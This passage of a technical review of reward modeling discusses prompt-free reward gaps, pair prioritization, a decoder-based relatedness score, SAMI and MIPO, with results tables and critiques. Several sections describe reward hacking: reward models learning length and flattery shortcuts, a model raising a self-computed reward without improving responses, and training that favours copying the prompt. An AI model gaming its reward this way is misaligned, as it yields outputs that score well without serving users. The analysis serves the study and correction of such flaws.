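At each training step, the method computes Δr₂ for a sample of pairs and updates the reward model only on those below a threshold. Pairs above it go back into the dataset, up to a limited number of times. To set the threshold, the method divides recent values of Δr₂ into a low and a high cluster and keeps a running average of the boundary.

"Small" here includes negative values, where the model prefers the rejected response when the prompt is left out. Training on such a pair either teaches the model something about the prompt or corrects a bias. When Δr₂ is large and positive, the model already prefers the chosen response whatever the prompt, and more training could strengthen that preference.

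Two artificial datasets show the effect. In the first, built from SHP, the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. A small Llama model trained on it in the ordinary way averaged 50.6% accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses first. Prioritizing pairs raised this to 55.8%. For the second, the researchers copied half of the pairs, added a request for a very long or very short response to the prompt, and swapped the labels to match. Adding these pairs lowered accuracy under ordinary training from 52.0% to 46.4%, and prioritizing raised it to 51.6%.

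The next table gives the results on ordinary data, averaged over three runs. RRM is an earlier method that adds deliberately mismatched prompts and responses to the training data.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Prioritized pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy, Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| RewardBench accuracy, Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, after DPO | 30.5 | 39.5 | 40.6 |
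| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, best of 32 responses | 35.8 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| MT-Bench, second turn, after DPO | 6.51 | 7.46 | 8.03 |

In the DPO rows, the reward model chose the best and worst of a language model's own responses, and the language model then trained on those pairs. The RewardBench gains are large compared with the spread between runs (0.01 to 0.03), but the 1.1-point advantage over RRM after DPO is about the size of that spread.

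The experiments lack a control that prioritizes pairs by the whole reward gap. Pairs with a small prompt-free gap will often have a small whole gap too, so the method partly amounts to training on pairs that are hard for the model to rank. The control would show how much splitting the gap contributes.

### A measure of relatedness that hardly predicts preference

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measured how closely a response relates to its prompt without using likelihoods. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, from the response alone. A low reconstruction error means that the response reveals its prompt. This resembles scoring p(x|y), the reverse direction of the likelihood ratio.

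The decoder takes its input from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a text by a small number of active features, here 192. The training data had 20,000 prompts with four responses each, most of them from three different models. What the four responses share should reflect the prompt, and differences in style should average out.

Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each chosen response to be longer or more flattering without changing its facts. The table shows how often the decoder's error was lower for the chosen response than for the alternative.

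| Decoder input | Chosen against rewrite | Chosen against rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 87.7% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary response embedding | 74.7% | 60.0% |

With sparse features, the decoder detected padding and flattery well but did no better than chance at finding the response that people preferred. Lu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the score adds information that preference labels lack. With ordinary embeddings, however, the decoder picked the preferred response 60% of the time, clearly above chance for 300 pairs, so relatedness and preference may not be as separate as the first row suggests.

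The near-chance result is still what one would expect from the planet pair. Both responses in a typical pair try to answer the prompt, so they differ more often in accuracy, completeness or tone than in how closely they relate to it. In safety pairs, the preferred response may be the less related one. A curator who plans to weight pairs by ΔG can check whether it tracks preference by counting how often the chosen response has the larger gap. If the share is close to half, the weights will mostly reflect something other than preference.

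### Why a score unrelated to preference can still help

Lu and colleagues then added the decoder's error, s, to the reward model's loss:

−log σ[(r_c − r_r) + k (s_c − s_r)]

When the chosen response has the lower error, the added term is negative and the pair has more influence on training than when the chosen response has the higher error. The method therefore gives more weight to a human label when relatedness supports it. For the roughly 7% of pairs where s_c exceeds s_r by more than 0.005, the method drops the term and trains normally. This exception is for refusals, which can look off topic even when they are right.

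The constant k is 64,000 for the larger model, because the errors differ so little. In the paper's example, an answer about tacos has an error of 0.7713 and its flowery rewrite has an error of 0.7767. Multiplied by k, the difference is about 350, far larger than an ordinary difference in reward. On those figures, the term works almost like a switch, giving a pair full influence when the chosen response has the lower error and nearly none when it has the higher one. Switching off pairs at random in another run would test whether relatedness was responsible for the gains.

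The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B.

| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| RRM | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 85.9 |
| With the decoder's error | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 |

Overall accuracy rose by 3.6 points, mostly from reasoning and hard chat questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat and safety fell slightly. On the 2-billion-parameter version, overall accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, below RRM's 75.5%, and safety accuracy fell by 4 points. Lu and colleagues chose k by comparing results on RewardBench itself, so the gains are probably somewhat larger than they would be on new data.

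Another test supports the idea that the score corrects for a reward model giving too little weight to the prompt. The researchers wrote two long versions of each helpful response, one of which drifted off topic. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the on-topic version higher only 50.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the new model. Given a long and a short version with the same content, the ordinary model scored one length higher about three quarters of the time, while the new model's choices were split almost evenly.

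A signal that barely predicts which response people prefer can still improve a reward model if the labels already supply the preference and the model tends to learn shortcuts. Relatedness still can't replace the labels. Lu and colleagues warn that their score may reward responses that are on topic but false.

### Training a model to raise the ratio

Other methods make the ratio itself the training goal. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) derives a version of DPO in which a distribution over responses alone, ζ(y), replaces the reference model. The DPO ratio then becomes π(y|x)/ζ(y), and its logarithm is the total gap if ζ(y) is the marginal likelihood. (The mutual information that Xiao, Ge and colleagues, in *InfoPO*, maximize to avoid relying on the Bradley-Terry model is a different quantity.)

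SAMI, which Fränken and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the idea to constitutions, meaning written principles for a model to follow. For each question x, it takes K constitutions and a response written under each. Its objective has two parts. One compares a response's likelihood under its own constitution with its average likelihood under all K, and the other compares it with the average likelihood of all K responses under that constitution. The model trains to raise the average of the two log ratios:

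½ log [ π(yᵢ|x, cᵢ) / mean over j of π(yᵢ|x, cⱼ) ] + ½ log [ π(yᵢ|x, cᵢ) / mean over l of π(y_l|x, cᵢ) ]

Each average includes the true pair, so neither log ratio can exceed log K. This ceiling is useful for training because the model gains little from raising a ratio that is already high. But SAMI needs a constitution that is separate from the question, so it can't use ordinary prompts.

*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) proposes a method called MIPO for ordinary prompts. The chosen response is the model's own response to the prompt, and the rejected response is one the same model wrote for an unrelated prompt. Standard DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with no human labels.

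The link to PMI comes from the earlier formula for finding the true response among several candidates. With two candidates, the odds that y₁ is the one written for x are exp(PMI₁ − PMI₂), which are exactly the odds in the Bradley-Terry model if the reward is PMI. DPO on such pairs therefore aims for the model

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [ π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y) ]^(1/β)

For example, suppose a model gives a generic reply a probability of 0.6 both after this prompt and across all prompts. It gives a specific reply a probability of 0.4 after this prompt and 0.004 across all prompts. With β at 1, the generic reply's weight stays at 0.6, while the specific reply's weight rises to 40. The trained model would give the specific reply 98.5% of the time.

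### What MIPO gained

Nam and colleagues tested this on school mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. The table shows the average accuracies. The third column is a control in which they trained the model by ordinary instruction tuning on the same kind of self-written responses, with no rejected ones. The last column is reinforcement learning with access to the correct answers.

| Model | Before training | Instruction tuning | MIPO | With correct answers |
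|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.7 | 35.5 | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72.6 | 66.9 | 75.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.7 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 90.4 |

Instruction tuning on the model's own responses lowered the average for every model, so the contrast with rejected responses must account for the gains. These gains are small except for the weakest model. MIPO's figures are the best results from several ways of choosing the rejected responses, so the comparison slightly favours it.

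Another control used random strings of letters and digits as the rejected responses. These strings also differ sharply from the chosen responses, but they produced smaller gains. The model seems to benefit from rejecting fluent text that belongs to a different prompt, not just from rejecting bad text.

The larger gains were in personalization, where a question comes with a description of the user. For example, someone might ask for an explanation of random variables and add that they have a PhD in mathematics or are in seventh grade. The rejected response is generated from the same question with either no description or another user's description. The next table gives the average win rate over three datasets, as judged by a larger language model.

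| Model | Prompt with description | MIPO | SAMI | Ratio under the model in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3 | 71.2 | 66.1 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.9 | 71.7 | 70.6 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 68.6 |

SAMI did about as well as MIPO except on one model. (In the last column, the paper repeats one dataset's figure for the two 3-billion-parameter models, probably by mistake.)

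The last column shows results from reinforcement learning that rewarded each response by its log ratio, computed with the model being trained. This training made little difference to four of the models and made the fifth much worse. A model can raise this reward by making a response less likely when the description is missing, without improving its responses when the description is present. MIPO avoids this because its target is the ratio under the original model, which stays fixed.

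### Prompt copying and longer responses

The formula for MIPO's target implies that the method could encourage copying the prompt. Suppose the example above had a third reply that repeats the question, with a probability of 0.001 after this prompt and one in a trillion across all prompts. Its ratio would be a billion, so its weight would be a million, compared with 40 for the useful reply. Training may not reach this target, because the model learns only from responses it wrote, and few of them will be copies. But training still pushes the model toward copying, and it would also favor a response that restates part of the prompt before answering.

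Longer responses could benefit in the same way, because each extra detail from the prompt adds to the total gap. Nam and colleagues' main measures can't rule out either effect. In personalization, the judge scored how well a response addressed the user's description, so a response that repeated the description might score well. The researchers acknowledge that such judges can favour wordy answers. Four other judges preferred a 70-billion-parameter model's post-MIPO responses 54% to 62% of the time, but they could share this bias.

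MIPO also made responses more varied, as measured by the word sequences they share. This is consistent with better personalization, but restating each user's description would also produce more variety. The accuracy gains are harder to explain by copying or length, because the grading checks only the final answer.

Anyone who trains on such pairs can start checking for both effects by comparing responses from before and after training on their average number of tokens and the share of their long word sequences that also appear in the prompt. If either rises sharply, a length-controlled comparison would show how much of the improvement remains.

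### Scoring steps of reasoning

The difference between two gaps is easier to interpret when the two texts differ in exactly the respect that matters. Lee and colleagues' contrastive score for steps in mathematical solutions has this property. With a correct answer a⁺, one wrong answer a⁻, and h for the question and the earlier steps, the score is

[log p(a⁺|h, step) − log p(a⁺|h)] − [log p(a⁻|h, step) − log p(a⁻|h)]

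This has the same form as ΔG, with the step in place of the prompt and the two answers in place of the chosen and rejected responses. The second likelihood is conditioned on the text before the step, so it doesn't require an empty prompt or an average over unrelated prompts.

Suppose a step raises the log-likelihood of the correct answer, 42, from −3.0 to −0.7 and lowers that of the wrong answer, 36, from −2.0 to −2.5. The step scores 2.3 + 0.5 = 2.8 nats. A step that only shows that the answer is even might raise both log-likelihoods by 0.6 and would score zero. Cheng and colleagues' score, which did badly at identifying correct answers, did not subtract the change for a wrong answer, so it still included any general effect the reasoning had on the likelihoods.

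These scores can replace human labels for training a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution instead of the whole. They require a known correct answer, which most preference data lack. They also measure whether a step points towards that answer, not whether the step is valid. A step that states the correct answer without justification would score very high, much as a response does when it copies the prompt.
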